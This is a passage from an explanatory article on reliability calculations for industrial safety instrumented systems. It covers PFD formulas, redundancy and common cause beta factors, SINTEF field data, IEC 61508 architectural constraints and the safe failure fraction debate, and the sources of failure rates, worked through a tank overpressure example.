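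An eight-hour repair adds only about 0.00002 to the tank's PFD. Repair time matters much more for equipment that is hard to reach. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a safety valve deep in a subsea well, with a λDU of 8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and a test every six months. Hidden faults contribute about 0.0175 to its PFD. A repair takes a month because the company has to hire a special rig, and that month adds 0.0058, about a third of the hidden-fault contribution. Repair time adds nothing if the plant stops the process during the repair, because there is then nothing to protect against. Time during which staff deliberately disable the function while the process runs adds to the PFD in the same way as repair time.

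### Two valves or three sensors

A designer could also install a second shutdown valve in the inlet pipe, so that closing either one stops the flow. Engineers call this arrangement 1oo2 ("one out of two") because one of the two channels is enough to perform the function. In a 2oo3 arrangement, two of three channels must signal for action.

If the channels fail independently, the probability that both valves in a 1oo2 arrangement have failed by time t is about (λDU × t)². Averaged over the test interval, this gives

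PFD (1oo2) ≈ (λDU × τ)² / 3

A 2oo3 arrangement fails when any two of its three channels have failed. There are three such pairs, each with the PFD of a 1oo2 arrangement, so

PFD (2oo3) ≈ (λDU × τ)²

Both formulas are special cases of a general formula for arrangements in which k of n channels must work. The function fails once m = n − k + 1 channels have failed. The PFD is the number of ways to choose m channels from n, multiplied by (λDU × τ)^m / (m + 1).

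For the tank, adding a second valve with perfect yearly tests reduces the valves' PFD from 0.0088 to about 0.0001, and the function's from 0.0114 to 0.0027. Also replacing the single sensor with three in a 2oo3 arrangement lowers the function's PFD to about 0.0006, which is in the SIL 3 range. The single logic unit then accounts for more than three-quarters of the remaining PFD. These results are too optimistic, because one shared cause can disable several channels at once. Such shared-cause failures, whose share of all failures is called the beta factor, often affect the result more than independent failures do.

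Engineers often multiply the average PFDs of two valves to get the PFD of the pair, but the result, (λDU × τ)² / 4, is a quarter too low even when the valves fail independently. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using FTA*, warn that most fault tree software makes this error, and they give a correction factor of 4/3 for pairs. The error grows with the number of channels. If three channels must all fail for the function to fail, the shortcut gives half the correct value.

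The reason is that staff test both valves at the same time, so both are most likely to be broken late in the interval. Finding one valve broken suggests that the last test was long ago, so the other is more likely to be broken too, even though neither fault caused the other. Staff can avoid this by testing the second valve halfway between tests of the first. According to *Calculation of system reliability metrics*, this staggered testing reduces the PFD of a 1oo2 arrangement by 38% without adding tests.

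### When demands are frequent

Multiplying the demand rate by the PFD gives impossible results when demands are frequent. If the tank had twelve demands a year instead of one, a PFD of 0.0114 would give 0.137 missed demands a year. But the function develops a hidden fault only 0.023 times a year, and the first missed demand reveals the fault. If staff then repair the function, missed demands cannot outnumber faults.

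Engineers therefore use the rate of dangerous failures per hour (PFH) for such functions. For a single channel, PFH equals λDU, provided the plant goes to a safe state whenever the self-tests detect a fault. The tank's function has a PFH of 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, which is SIL 1 on the hourly scale and corresponds to one dangerous failure in 44 years.

The two methods give the same answer for the tank at two demands a year. At one demand a year, the low-demand calculation is still about 36% too high if staff repair the function after the first missed demand, because it also counts further demands that might occur before the next test. Rausand and Lundteigen comment in *Solutions for problems in Reliability of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) that IEC 61508 does not fully explain why the boundary between the modes is one demand a year.

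Detected faults also matter more when demands are more frequent. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Calculation of PFH* gives the example of a function that receives one demand a week and takes 24 hours to restore after a fault is detected. There is about a 14% chance that a demand arrives before staff have restored it.

The PFH formula for a single channel leaves out the test interval, τ, because tests do not change how often the channel fails. For two channels, PFH is λDU² × τ if only hidden independent failures count. One valve can respond to every demand while the other is broken, so successful shutdowns do not prove that both work. Unless operators test each valve separately, they might not find out that one has failed until the other fails too.

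### Fault trees and Markov models

The simple formulas suit a function like the tank's, which engineers can draw as a chain of separate blocks for the sensor, logic unit and valve. In a reliability block diagram, the function works as long as a path of working blocks connects one end to the other. Some systems do not divide neatly into separate blocks, for instance because one component supports several others.

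A fault tree starts from the failure of interest, such as "the inlet stays open at high pressure", and works backwards through its causes. Engineers connect causes with an AND gate if all must occur and an OR gate if any one is enough. They then look for the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of faults that produce the failure. Adding the probabilities of these combinations gives a close estimate of the failure's total probability.

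Lundteigen's example is a firewater system with two pumps driven by the same engine. The failure of both pumps is one minimal cut set. The engine, the valve, the pressure transmitter and the controller each form another on their own. The second pump therefore gives no protection against an engine failure.

Any fault tree made of AND and OR gates has an equivalent block diagram, so neither method is mathematically superior. Lundteigen finds, however, that analysts tend to include more causes when they start from the failure, as in a fault tree. For a car that must start, a block diagram might show the battery, ignition, starter motor and fuel system, while a fault tree might also include a driver locked out by a lost key.

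Block diagrams and fault trees treat each component as either working or failed, but a Markov model can represent intermediate conditions. The model lists the possible states of a system and the rates at which the system moves between them. If each of two identical valves can be working, broken with an alarm or broken without one, the pair has six possible states. Engineers calculate the probability of each state over time, then add the probabilities of the states in which the function is lost. The calculation usually assumes constant rates, so the chance of moving to another state depends only on the present state and not on how long the system has been in it.

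This makes Markov models useful for studying repairs in redundant systems. Lundteigen and Rausand use simpler formulas to show how much the repair strategy can matter. In their example, two channels each have a λDU of 10⁻⁶ per hour, a yearly test and a repair time of one month. Hidden faults give a PFD of about 0.00003. If staff disconnect both channels whenever they repair one, while the process keeps running, the repairs add about 0.0015, more than fifty times as much. If staff isolate only the broken channel, the repairs add less than 0.00004.

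For ordinary repair times, the choice of method makes little difference. Lundteigen compared the simple formulas, which count only hidden failures, with the fuller ones in IEC 61508, which engineers can derive from Markov models. She used the same data for both: one hidden and ten detected dangerous failures per million hours, a yearly test and an eight-hour repair. These are her results for independent channels:

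| Arrangement | PFD, simple formulas | PFD, IEC 61508 formulas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 4.38 × 10⁻³ | 4.47 × 10⁻³ | 2% |
| 1oo2 | 2.56 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.69 × 10⁻⁵ | 5% |
| 2oo3 | 7.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.06 × 10⁻⁵ | 5% |
| 1oo4 | 1.18 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 14% |

Lundteigen concludes that the simple formulas are good enough for most evaluations, except where repairs take weeks or months. Both sets of formulas assume, among other things, constant failure rates and perfect proof tests, so their close agreement does not validate those assumptions. For the tank, a test that misses a tenth of the valve's hidden faults raises the function's PFD by 69%, far more than any difference in the table.

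## How much does redundancy help when components fail together?

A second shutdown valve would cut the PFD of the tank's valves from 0.0088 to about 0.0001, but only if the two valves failed independently. Both might have the same undersized spring, or one technician might adjust both wrongly. A common cause failure occurs when one cause makes several channels fail at the same time, or too close together for staff to repair one before the next fails.

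### The beta-factor model

Engineers usually allow for such failures with a single number. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that also disable the other channels. The model, as Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, explain, splits the failure rate λ into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a shared part, βλ. A pair of valves is then out of order either because each has developed its own fault or because one cause has disabled both:

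PFD (1oo2) ≈ ((1 − β) × λDU × τ)² / 3 + β × λDU × τ / 2

The squared term is the earlier formula for two independent valves, but with a slightly lower failure rate. The other term is the formula for a single valve, because a shared cause makes the pair behave like one valve.

The table applies the formula to the tank, assuming perfect yearly tests. SINTEF's 2013 data handbook gave a β of 5% for shutdown valves. Hauge and colleagues proposed 12% after studying failures at six installations. Their highest estimate for a single installation was 40%.

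| β | Independent part | Shared part | PFD of the two valves | Improvement over one valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00010 | 0 | 0.00010 | 86-fold |
| 1% | 0.00010 | 0.00009 | 0.00019 | 47-fold |
| 5% | 0.00009 | 0.00044 | 0.00053 | 17-fold |
| 12% | 0.00008 | 0.00105 | 0.00113 | 7.7-fold |
| 40% | 0.00004 | 0.00350 | 0.00354 | 2.5-fold |

Shared causes account for most of the pair's PFD even when β is small, because the independent part is proportional to the square of λDU × τ, while the shared part is proportional to λDU × τ itself. For the tank, λDU × τ is about 0.0175, and its square is only 0.0003. The shared part is larger once β exceeds about 1.1%, and at 12% it makes up 93% of the PFD. However reliable each valve is, adding the second cannot improve the PFD by more than a factor of 1/β, about 8 here. More frequent testing also helps less than it would with independent valves,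 because halving the test interval quarters the independent part but only halves the shared part.

The second valve still solves the tank's problem, even with a β of 12%. It lowers the whole function's PFD from 0.0114 to 0.0038, comfortably within SIL 2, so the function would miss a demand about once in 266 years instead of once in 88. Independent valves would not have been much better, with a PFD of 0.0027, because the single sensor and logic unit contribute 0.0026 in either case.

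### More valves and other voting arrangements

In the standard beta-factor model, a shared cause disables every channel, however many there are. A third valve in the tank's inlet pipe would therefore lower the valves' PFD only from 0.00113 to 0.00105. The model understates the benefit of the third valve, because a shared cause can disable two valves and leave the third working.

SINTEF's PDS method corrects for this. It defines β for a pair of components and multiplies the shared part by a factor C that depends on the voting arrangement:

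shared part = C × β × λDU × τ / 2

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, list the factors, including these:

| Channels that must work | 2 installed | 3 installed | 4 installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | – | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 3 | – | – | 2.8 |

The values for three channels follow if we assume that a shared cause that disables two particular channels also disables the third half the time. All three then fail together at a rate of 0.5βλ, which gives the factor of 0.5 for a 1oo3 arrangement. A 2oo3 arrangement also fails when a shared cause disables exactly two channels. Each of the three possible pairs fails this way at a rate of 0.5βλ, which adds 1.5βλ and brings the total to 2.0βλ.

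The choice of model matters more as the number of valves grows. In this table, any one valve can stop the flow, and β is 12% in the last two columns.

| Valves | PFD if independent | PFD, standard beta-factor model | PFD, PDS method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00010 | 0.00113 | 0.00113 |
| 3 | 0.0000013 | 0.00105 | 0.00053 |
| 4 | 0.00000002 | 0.00105 | 0.00032 |

Under the PDS method, a third valve halves the PFD and a fourth reduces it by another 40%. If the valves were independent, each addition would reduce it by a factor of more than 70. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2010), in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, warn that uncritical analysis can produce extremely good but unrealistic figures. Two failures in a hundred million demands would be an unrealistic figure for a set of ordinary valves.

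Common cause failures also lower the SIL of the most ambitious design for the tank, which has two valves and three sensors in a 2oo3 arrangement. Assuming independent failures, its PFD was about 0.0006, in the SIL 3 range. With the PDS factors and the values that Hauge and colleagues proposed in 2015 (12% for valves and 15% for sensors), it is about 0.0022, which is only SIL 2. Even the older values of 5% and 6% give 0.0012, which is still SIL 2. With the 2015 values, using three sensors instead of one reduces the sensors' part of the PFD by a factor of about three, compared with more than a hundred if they failed independently. Two sensors in a 1oo2 arrangement would give a lower PFD, but designers often choose 2oo3 voting because it causes fewer spurious trips.

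*SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a presentation from The 61508 Association, has a worked example with a similar result. The example combines three pressure transmitters in 2oo3 with two valves in 1oo2 and uses a β of 10% for both groups. The total PFD is 0.0013, and the valves account for about four-fifths of it.

### The SINTEF field study

Until 2015, beta factors for the oil and gas industry came mostly from expert judgement and nuclear data. The nuclear industry had been pooling records of common cause failures from several countries since the 1990s, but oil and gas had little comparable data. Hauge and colleagues set out to collect some from six Norwegian installations, offshore and onshore.

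SINTEF's researchers reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications, the reports that staff file when equipment needs attention, covering three to four years at each site. In meetings of three to five days, they worked with the plant's automation, process and maintenance specialists to classify each failure as safe, dangerous detected or dangerous undetected. They then looked for dangerous undetected failures of similar components that had the same root cause and were found in the same test or at about the same time.

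| Equipment | Number installed | Dangerous undetected failures | Of these, in common cause events | β in 2013 handbook | β proposed in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 1,120 | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Blowdown valves, which release pressure | 228 | 73 | 17 | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers, which close air ducts | 458 | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
| Relief valves | 2,356 | 148 | 32 | 5% | 11% |
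| Gas detectors | 2,239 | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Fire detectors | 5,921 | 65 | 19 | 7% | 15% |
| Process transmitters | 1,746 | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

The proposed values are two to four times the old ones. Hauge and colleagues conclude that earlier predictions for redundant systems may have been too optimistic.

Estimating a beta factor from these counts takes a good deal of judgement. Level transmitters, a type of process transmitter, had 54 dangerous undetected failures. Thirteen of them occurred in three common cause events, which disabled nine, two and two transmitters. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 24%. If each event counts as only a double failure, the result is 13%. A third method estimates how likely a particular transmitter is to fail along with another in its group. It gives 18% if every group contains nine transmitters, but the records did not show the true group sizes. The researchers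 relied mainly on the third method and then adjusted the results, usually downwards. They settled on 15% for all process transmitters and proposed 20% for fire dampers, although the method gave 37% for the dampers.

The estimate of β from these data could be too high or too low. Most of the shutdown valves worked alone rather than in redundant pairs, so many of the events involved valves in different safety functions. Two valves at opposite ends of a plant may share fewer causes of failure than two in the same pipe, or they may share a design fault that affects both equally. The study also left out shared-cause failures that emerged in successive tests, which tends to make β too low.

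The variation between sites is a larger problem. The estimates for shutdown valves ranged from 5% at one installation to 40% at another. Some installations had no common cause failures for certain equipment, while at one installation every dangerous undetected failure of a fire damper was part of a common cause event. An average of 12% is therefore a poor predictor for any particular plant. The estimates also rest on few events, only 12 for shutdown valves.

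SINTEF has since lowered its values to 8% for shutdown valves and 10% for level transmitters, in *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (2021), a handbook by Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke. These are still well above the 2013 values of 5% and 6%. The handbook cites the same 12,000 notifications as the basis for its beta factors, so the reduction probably reflects judgement more than new evidence. With a β of 8%, the tank's second valve cuts the valves' PFD by a factor of eleven, to 0.0008.

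### Why components failed together

A common cause failure needs a root cause and a coupling factor, something that exposes several components to that cause. If sand in a pipe makes two similar valves fail, the sand is the root cause, and the valves' shared location and similar design are the coupling factors.

Hauge and colleagues attributed 45% of the common cause problems with shutdown valves to design, 35% to operation, maintenance and modifications, and 20% to the environment. In one event, 19 valves closed too slowly because of poorly designed hydraulic connections. In another, 11 valves were of a type that opens on loss of power, but their locations needed valves that close. Temperature changes altered the viscosity of the hydraulic oil and slowed six more valves.

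Maintenance and operation contributed more to the failures of pressure transmitters. Staff had set the measuring range backwards on three transmitters and calibrated five others incorrectly. Nearly all these failures are systematic, and identical equipment makes it easy to repeat the same mistake.

Staff often missed signs that failures shared a cause. Six fire dampers on one air inlet failed a test, and the same six failed again two years later, but nobody investigated the cause further. Many multiple failures were not recorded as common cause failures, even after several alarms or tests had revealed the same fault. When a valve closed too slowly, staff sometimes operated it repeatedly until it passed.

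Some apparent common-cause failures are really failures of a shared component. At one facility, several shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. They shared a hydraulic power unit, and air had probably remained in its lines after a recent overhaul. Hauge and colleagues recommend including such a unit in the calculation as a separate component. If the tank's two valves needed the same air supply to close, engineers would need to include the air supply's failure rate in the sum, along with those of the sensor and logic unit.

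### Defences

A plant can remove the root cause of shared failures, for instance by filtering out sand, or weaken the coupling between components. Physical separation helps against local hazards such as sea spray. Diverse technology, such as two level sensors that work on different principles, helps when a change in the liquid would mislead only one kind of sensor. Hauge and colleagues expect diverse technology to bring less benefit for valves and pressure transmitters, whose performance depends less on operating conditions. Diversity can also introduce errors, because technicians get less practice with each type of device.

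Assigning different people to maintain each channel makes it less likely that one person's mistake disables both. This matters because a valve left wrongly adjusted after a test stays out of order until the next test, twice as long as the formula assumes.

Staggered testing also shortens the time that shared faults go undetected. If the yearly tests of the tank's two valves are six months apart, a fault that disables both goes undetected for three months on average instead of six, because the next test of either valve reveals it. This halves the part of the PFD that comes from shared faults, provided that staff who find one broken valve check the other immediately.

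IEC 61508 gives credit for such measures through a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions, which leads to a β between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. Hauge and colleagues found this upper limit too low for some facilities. They also criticise the checklist as insensitive, because better separation alone may not change the result. Their version starts from the average β for each type of equipment and adjusts it for how well the plant controls each known cause. In their example for shutdown valves, the adjustment reduces β from 12% to 9.5%. If every question applied, β could range from 1.2% for a plant with excellent defences throughout to 36% for one with none.

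No plant can check its own beta factor quickly. With a β of 12%, a shared cause would disable the tank's pair of valves about once in 480 years, and a plant with fifty such pairs would average one such failure about every ten years. Hauge and colleagues suggest combining the value assumed in design with the plant's experience. Ten years without a common cause failure would then justify lowering β somewhat, but not to zero.

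## Why do the standards demand redundancy even when the calculation meets the target?

If staff test the tank's function every six months, its calculated PFD is 0.0057, well within SIL 2. Under IEC 61508, the design may still count only as SIL 1 because it has a single shutdown valve. The standard also sets architectural constraints, which specify how many faults the sensors, the logic unit and the valves must each tolerate at a given level. A function qualifies only for the lower of the levels that its PFD and its architecture support. More frequent proof tests improve the PFD but don't raise the level that the architecture supports.

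### Protection against an optimistic calculation

The standards demand redundancy because the calculated PFD may be too low. A designer who underestimates failure rates gets a low PFD and may choose a design that is too simple, which the plant must later modify. Lundteigen and Rausand (2006), in *Assessment of Hardware Safety Integrity Requirements*, list several reasons to distrust the result. The calculation usually covers only random hardware failures and leaves out software. Analysts may overlook a way that a device can fail, and the failure data are uncertain. Better models can remove some of these weaknesses, but not the uncertainty in the data.

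A second valve helps protect the tank against such errors. If the valve develops hidden faults three times as often as the engineers assumed, the PFD of a function with one valve and six-monthly tests rises from 0.0057 to 0.0145, and the function drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1. With two valves and a beta factor of 12%, the same error raises the PFD from 0.0019 to 0.0031, and the function stays in SIL 2. The second valve helps even if nobody knows about the error, but it doesn't protect against a trip point that someone has set too high.

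### Three inputs to the rule

The first input is hardware fault tolerance, the number of dangerous faults a subsystem can have and still perform its function. If k of n channels must work, the fault tolerance is n − k. A single valve has a fault tolerance of 0, while a 1oo2 pair and a 2oo3 arrangement of three sensors each have 1. Two sensors that must both signal before the function acts have a fault tolerance of 0. Fault tolerance doesn't depend on what causes the faults, so a pair of valves has a fault tolerance of 1 even if one batch of bad hydraulic oil could disable both.

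The second is the type of device. A device is type A if engineers know all the ways it can fail, can fully determine how it behaves when it fails, and have enough dependable field data to support its claimed failure rates. Any other device is type B. According to Lundteigen, valves and simple switches are usually type A, while controllers and "smart" sensors with their own processors are usually type B.

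The third is the safe failure fraction (SFF), the share of all failures that are either safe or dangerous but automatically detected:

SFF = (λS + λDD) / (λS + λDD + λDU)

Here λS is the rate of safe failures. Diagnostic coverage compares only the two dangerous rates. Under the standards, detected dangerous failures count in a device's favour on the assumption that staff repair them promptly and protect the process in the meantime. The logic unit may help by changing the voting, for example from 2oo3 to 1oo2 when one of the three sensors reports a fault.

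### Route 1H

IEC 61508 offers two ways to apply the constraints. One of them, Route 1H, uses all three inputs. The table shows the highest safety integrity level that a subsystem of identical devices can support.

| Safe failure fraction | Type A, tolerance 0 | Type A, tolerance 1 | Type A, tolerance 2 | Type B, tolerance 0 | Type B, tolerance 1 | Type B, tolerance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
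| Below 60% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

A type B smart pressure sensor with a safe failure fraction of 85% supports only SIL 1 on its own. Using it in a SIL 2 function requires a fault tolerance of 1, so the designer has to install two sensors in 1oo2 or three in 2oo3.

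Lundteigen combines this sensor with a type B logic unit with a safe failure fraction of 95% and a type A valve with one of 62%. Both support SIL 2 as single devices, so only the sensor needs redundancy. If the tank's equipment had the same types and fractions, Route 1H would add redundancy where it helps little. With six-monthly tests and a beta factor of 15%, a second sensor would lower the function's PFD from 0.0057 to 0.0048, while a second valve would lower it to 0.0019.

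In most entries of the table, each extra fault tolerated raises the allowed level by one, as if every added device improved the PFD tenfold. The tank's second valve, with a beta factor of 12%, improves it by less than that. Groups of different devices get even more credit, because the designer adds the group's fault tolerance to the level of its best channel. In one of Lundteigen's examples, two channels that support SIL 1 and one that supports SIL 2 together reach SIL 4. Because a design must satisfy both the table and the calculation, such a group would still need a PFD below 0.0001, which shared causes make very hard to achieve.

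### Route 2H and the process industry's table

Route 2H drops the safe failure fraction and the distinction between types A and B. Instead, it sets a minimum fault tolerance for each level and requires good field data. *I Think I Might Be Losing My Faith in SFF*, a blog post from the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, traces the route to a debate in the IEC 61508 committee around 2008. The route entered the standard with the 2010 edition.

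The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 gave the process industry its own simple table of minimum redundancy. For sensors, valves and non-programmable logic, the minimum depended only on the safety integrity level. For programmable logic units, it also depended on the safe failure fraction.

| Required level | Minimum fault tolerance, Route 2H | Minimum fault tolerance for sensors and valves, IEC 61511 (2003) |
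|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SIL 2, low demand | 0 | 1 |
| SIL 2, high demand or continuous | 1 | 1 |
| SIL 3 | 1 | 2 |
| SIL 4 | 2 | Follow IEC 61508 |

Under certain conditions, the 2003 edition of IEC 61511 let designers reduce these minimums by one. Lundteigen and Rausand observe that without this reduction, that edition would usually have required more redundancy than IEC 61508. According to *The 2016 Version of IEC 61511* in The Safety Critical Systems Handbook, the 2016 edition revised the table and deleted the term "safe failure fraction". The 2016 minimums match those of Route 2H.

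The field data for Route 2H must come from similar devices in similar conditions. Lundteigen cites the certification company exida, which suggests 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications. A manufacturer with 1,000 devices in service would need 3.4 years to collect that many hours, and would depend on its customers to record failures properly. A change to the hardware or software can invalidate the record.

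Engineers must also allow for uncertainty in the failure rate rather than use its average, for instance by showing with 90% confidence that the PFD is within the limit. This raises the calculated PFD, and Lundteigen notes that the designer may have to add a device after all. But the designer can instead test more often, which is not an option under Route 1H.

Route 2H is of little use for new products because they have no field record. Analog Devices adds that the route's redundancy requirements are a burden for equipment such as robot safety systems, where space, weight and cost are limited.

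### One valve or two?

Whether the tank needs a second valve depends on which rule the designer follows. Route 1H accepts a single type A valve for SIL 2 if its safe failure fraction is at least 60%. The tank's valve is type A, with a λDU of 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and no self-tests, so its safe failure fraction depends entirely on how often it closes without need. To reach 60%, it must have at least 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ safe failures per hour, or one needless closure every 38 years. A valve with the same rate of hidden failures but fewer needless closures supports only SIL 1 on its own and needs a second valve for SIL 2.

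| Rule | Valves needed for SIL 2 |
|---|---|
| Route 1H, safe failure fraction below 60% | 2 |
| Route 1H, safe failure fraction of 60% or more | 1 |
| Route 2H, low demand | 1, with sufficient field data |
| Route 2H, high demand | 2, with sufficient field data |
| IEC 61511 (2003) | 2, or 1 if the conditions for a reduction hold |
| IEC 61511 (2016), low demand | 1 |

With six-monthly tests and the assumed values for the sensor and logic unit, a single valve would pass the calculation under Route 2H if field data showed with enough confidence that its λDU was below about 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, twice the assumed value. But the tank's one demand a year lies on the boundary between low and high demand, so whether the plant needs a second valve under Route 2H depends on how those terms are defined.

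How a test is classified can also change whether one valve is enough. Lundteigen and Rausand pointed out in 2006 that the standards did not clearly separate diagnostic tests from proof tests, and that other engineers had proposed partial-stroke tests as a way to raise the safe failure fraction. Suppose an automatic monthly partial-stroke test finds 60% of the tank valve's hidden faults. If it counts as a diagnostic test, those faults become detected ones, the safe failure fraction is at least 60%, and one valve is enough for SIL 2. If the same test counts as a proof test, the fraction doesn't change.

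### The case against the safe failure fraction

Under the formula, any safe failure raises the safe failure fraction, even one that the manufacturer could have avoided. A device with two safe failures, one dangerous detected failure and one dangerous undetected failure per million hours has a fraction of 3/4, or 75%. A second version has eight safe failures but is otherwise identical, so its fraction is 9/10, or 90%. A third version has the original number of failures but better self-tests.

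| Version | Safe | Dangerous detected | Dangerous undetected | SFF | PFD with yearly tests | Highest level as a single type B device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 | 1 | 75% | 0.0044 | SIL 1 |
| More safe failures | 8 | 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.0044 | SIL 2 |
| Better self-tests | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 90% | 0.0018 | SIL 2 |

The second version gains a level even though it fails two and a half times as often as the original and is no more likely to act on a demand. The third version has 60% fewer hidden failures but gets the same credit.

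One possible defence is that a needless closure can reveal a hidden fault. *Effect of Safe Failures on the Reliability of Safety Instrumented Systems* (2008), a master's thesis at NTNU, tested this with a Markov model of a shutdown valve that protects against overpressure, much like the tank's. The model assumed that staff find and repair every fault in the valve after a needless closure. Even so, safe failures had a significant effect on the PFD only when the dangerous failure rate was high or the fraction was close to 100%. The thesis concludes that safe failures do not justify less redundancy. This is probably because they are too infrequent. At the rate given above, eight per million hours, one occurs about every 14 years, so a yearly proof test will nearly always find a hidden fault first.

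Yoshimura and Sato (2008), in *Safety Achieved by the Safe Failure Fraction (SFF) in IEC 61508*, looked at accidents rather than the PFD. They sorted systems into six types, modelled those in which the fraction matters most, and calculated how often hazardous events would occur. The limits on the fraction improved safety negligibly in some cases and reduced it by an amount that was not negligible in others, so they recommended suspending the limits. The result applies to the systems they modelled, but a large benefit in other systems is unlikely because the fraction matters less there.

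The fraction can also penalise good equipment. An Analog Devices post compares two devices that each have 50 hidden dangerous failures per billion hours. The first uses expensive, reliable components and has no self-tests. The second uses cheap components that fail dangerously 5,000 times per billion hours, but its self-tests detect 99% of those failures. The calculation gives both the same result, but only the cheap device has a fraction high enough for SIL 3 without redundancy. In the post's LinkedIn poll on which device people would prefer, the 58 votes split evenly. Of the ten voters who belonged to the responsible IEC working group, seven chose the reliable device.

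An average can also hide a weak part. Analog Devices' *Understanding Safe Failure Fraction* describes a temperature probe with 400 failures per billion hours, 99% of them detected, connected to a converter with 66 failures per billion hours. Even if every converter failure were dangerous and undetected, the pair would still have a safe failure fraction of about 85%.

Lundteigen and Rausand (2009), in *Architectural constraints in IEC 61508*, conclude that the safe failure fraction is "an unnecessary concept" that should not be used to set fault tolerance. They think the constraints themselves may still be needed to compensate for systematic failures. Redundancy compensates for these failures best when the channels differ, because identical channels share design mistakes.

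In their 2006 paper they had suggested a replacement, the diagnostic failure fraction, which divides detected dangerous failures by all failures. For the original device in the table it is 25%. Adding safe failures lowers it to 10%, and better self-tests raise it to 40%, so the version with better self-tests scores higher, as it should. The limits of 60%, 90% and 99% would need new values, because the new fraction has a different range.

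### What the defenders can answer

The main argument for the constraints is that they guard against unknown errors in the data. This is a good argument for a minimum fault tolerance, as the tank's second valve showed, but a poor one for the safe failure fraction, because engineers calculate the fraction from the same doubtful failure rates. If the original device really has three hidden failures per million hours instead of one, its true fraction is 50%, and as a type B device it should not be used alone at any level. An engineer who underestimated the hidden failures will still calculate 75% and accept the device for SIL 1. If all the rates are too low by the same factor, the fraction is still correct, but it doesn't show that the device fails more often than expected.

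The 2010 edition removed the most absurd ways to raise the fraction but left the basic flaw in place. Under the earlier text, a failure counted as safe as long as it wasn't dangerous, so a manufacturer could raise the fraction by adding parts that had nothing to do with the safety function. The Safety Critical Systems Handbook's *The 2010 Version of IEC 61508* notes that the new edition stressed that only failures which force a safe state count as safe. In the example, the fraction drops back to 75% if the six extra safe failures are burnt-out indicator lamps, but stays at 90% if they are needless valve closures. The main limit on deliberate abuse is that customers dislike equipment that stops production for no reason.

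Some of the LinkedIn voters who preferred the device with self-tests had a better argument. They seemed to assume that self-tests would also catch failures missing from the calculation, such as those caused by design mistakes. That is plausible for electronics, where a test that compares two readings can reveal a fault whatever its cause. But it justifies giving credit only for detected failures, as the diagnostic failure fraction would. Despite its doubts, Analog Devices acknowledges that a simple rule can't cover every case and that the fraction may be an acceptable compromise.

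### The third edition

The new edition of IEC 61508 will probably keep the rule. The draft of Part 2 that IEC (2025) circulated for voting still has a clause on architectural constraints, separate tables for type A and type B devices, and an annex on calculating the safe failure fraction. IEC's (2026) catalogue entry for Part 2 lists new requirements on diagnostic functions and common cause failures, but no change to the safe failure fraction or to fault tolerance. Analog Devices had reported proposals for "balanced architectures", which might have dealt with weak parts hidden in an average, but the entry doesn't list them by that name.

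Process plants that follow the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 already set their fault tolerance without using the safe failure fraction. A manufacturer certifying a new smart sensor will probably still need the fraction, because Route 2H requires field data and a new sensor has none.

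## Where do the failure rates come from, and how far can they be trusted?

Every PFD calculated for the tank depends on assumed failure rates, especially the valve's λDU of 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the valve's true rate is three times as high, the function's PFD with a yearly test is 0.029 instead of 0.0114. Engineers get these rates from pooled records of many plants, manufacturers' analyses, the plant's own maintenance history and expert judgement.

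### Four sources

A field failure rate is the number of hidden dangerous failures divided by the hours in service. Counting the failures is the hard part, because a maintenance record may not make clear whether a fault would have disabled the safety function. SINTEF's 2021 handbook draws on data from 54 Norwegian oil and gas facilities, covering more than 3 billion operating hours of equipment above the seabed. Equipment experts and plant staff reviewed about 30,000 maintenance notifications and work orders by hand and classified each failure. OREDA, an organisation through which oil and gas companies exchange reliability data, publishes similar handbooks.

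Manufacturers usually get failure rates from a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA). An analyst lists a device's components, looks up how often and in what ways each one fails, and works out how each failure would affect the device and whether the self-tests would detect it. Adding up the results gives the rates of safe, detected and undetected failures. Chalupa (2024) did this for a pressure sensor in *2051 Pressure Transmitter with 4-20mA HART*, as one step towards certification under IEC 61508. The method works for a product not yet in use, but its accuracy depends on the component data. The certification company exida, which carries out many such analyses, acknowledges in *Combining field failure data* that the method can "generate nonsense" without a good component handbook.

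Manufacturers also know how many devices customers return under warranty. exida's *Two Billion Hours Failure Modes FMEDA Failure Data* advises against calculating rates from returns alone, mainly because customers don't report every failure. Unreported failures make the rate too low, since the devices' operating hours still count.

A plant's own history reflects its actual conditions, but it covers few devices. *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (Hauge and Lundteigen, 2008) recommends that staff record every failure they find in tests, in normal operation or on a demand. An unplanned shutdown can serve as an extra test, because many plants automatically log which valves closed. Staff still have to check the log and investigate the valves that didn't close.

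Analysts use expert judgement where data are lacking. SINTEF relied on it for logic units, which have little field data, and for estimating how many faults self-tests and proof tests find.

### Predictions compared with field data

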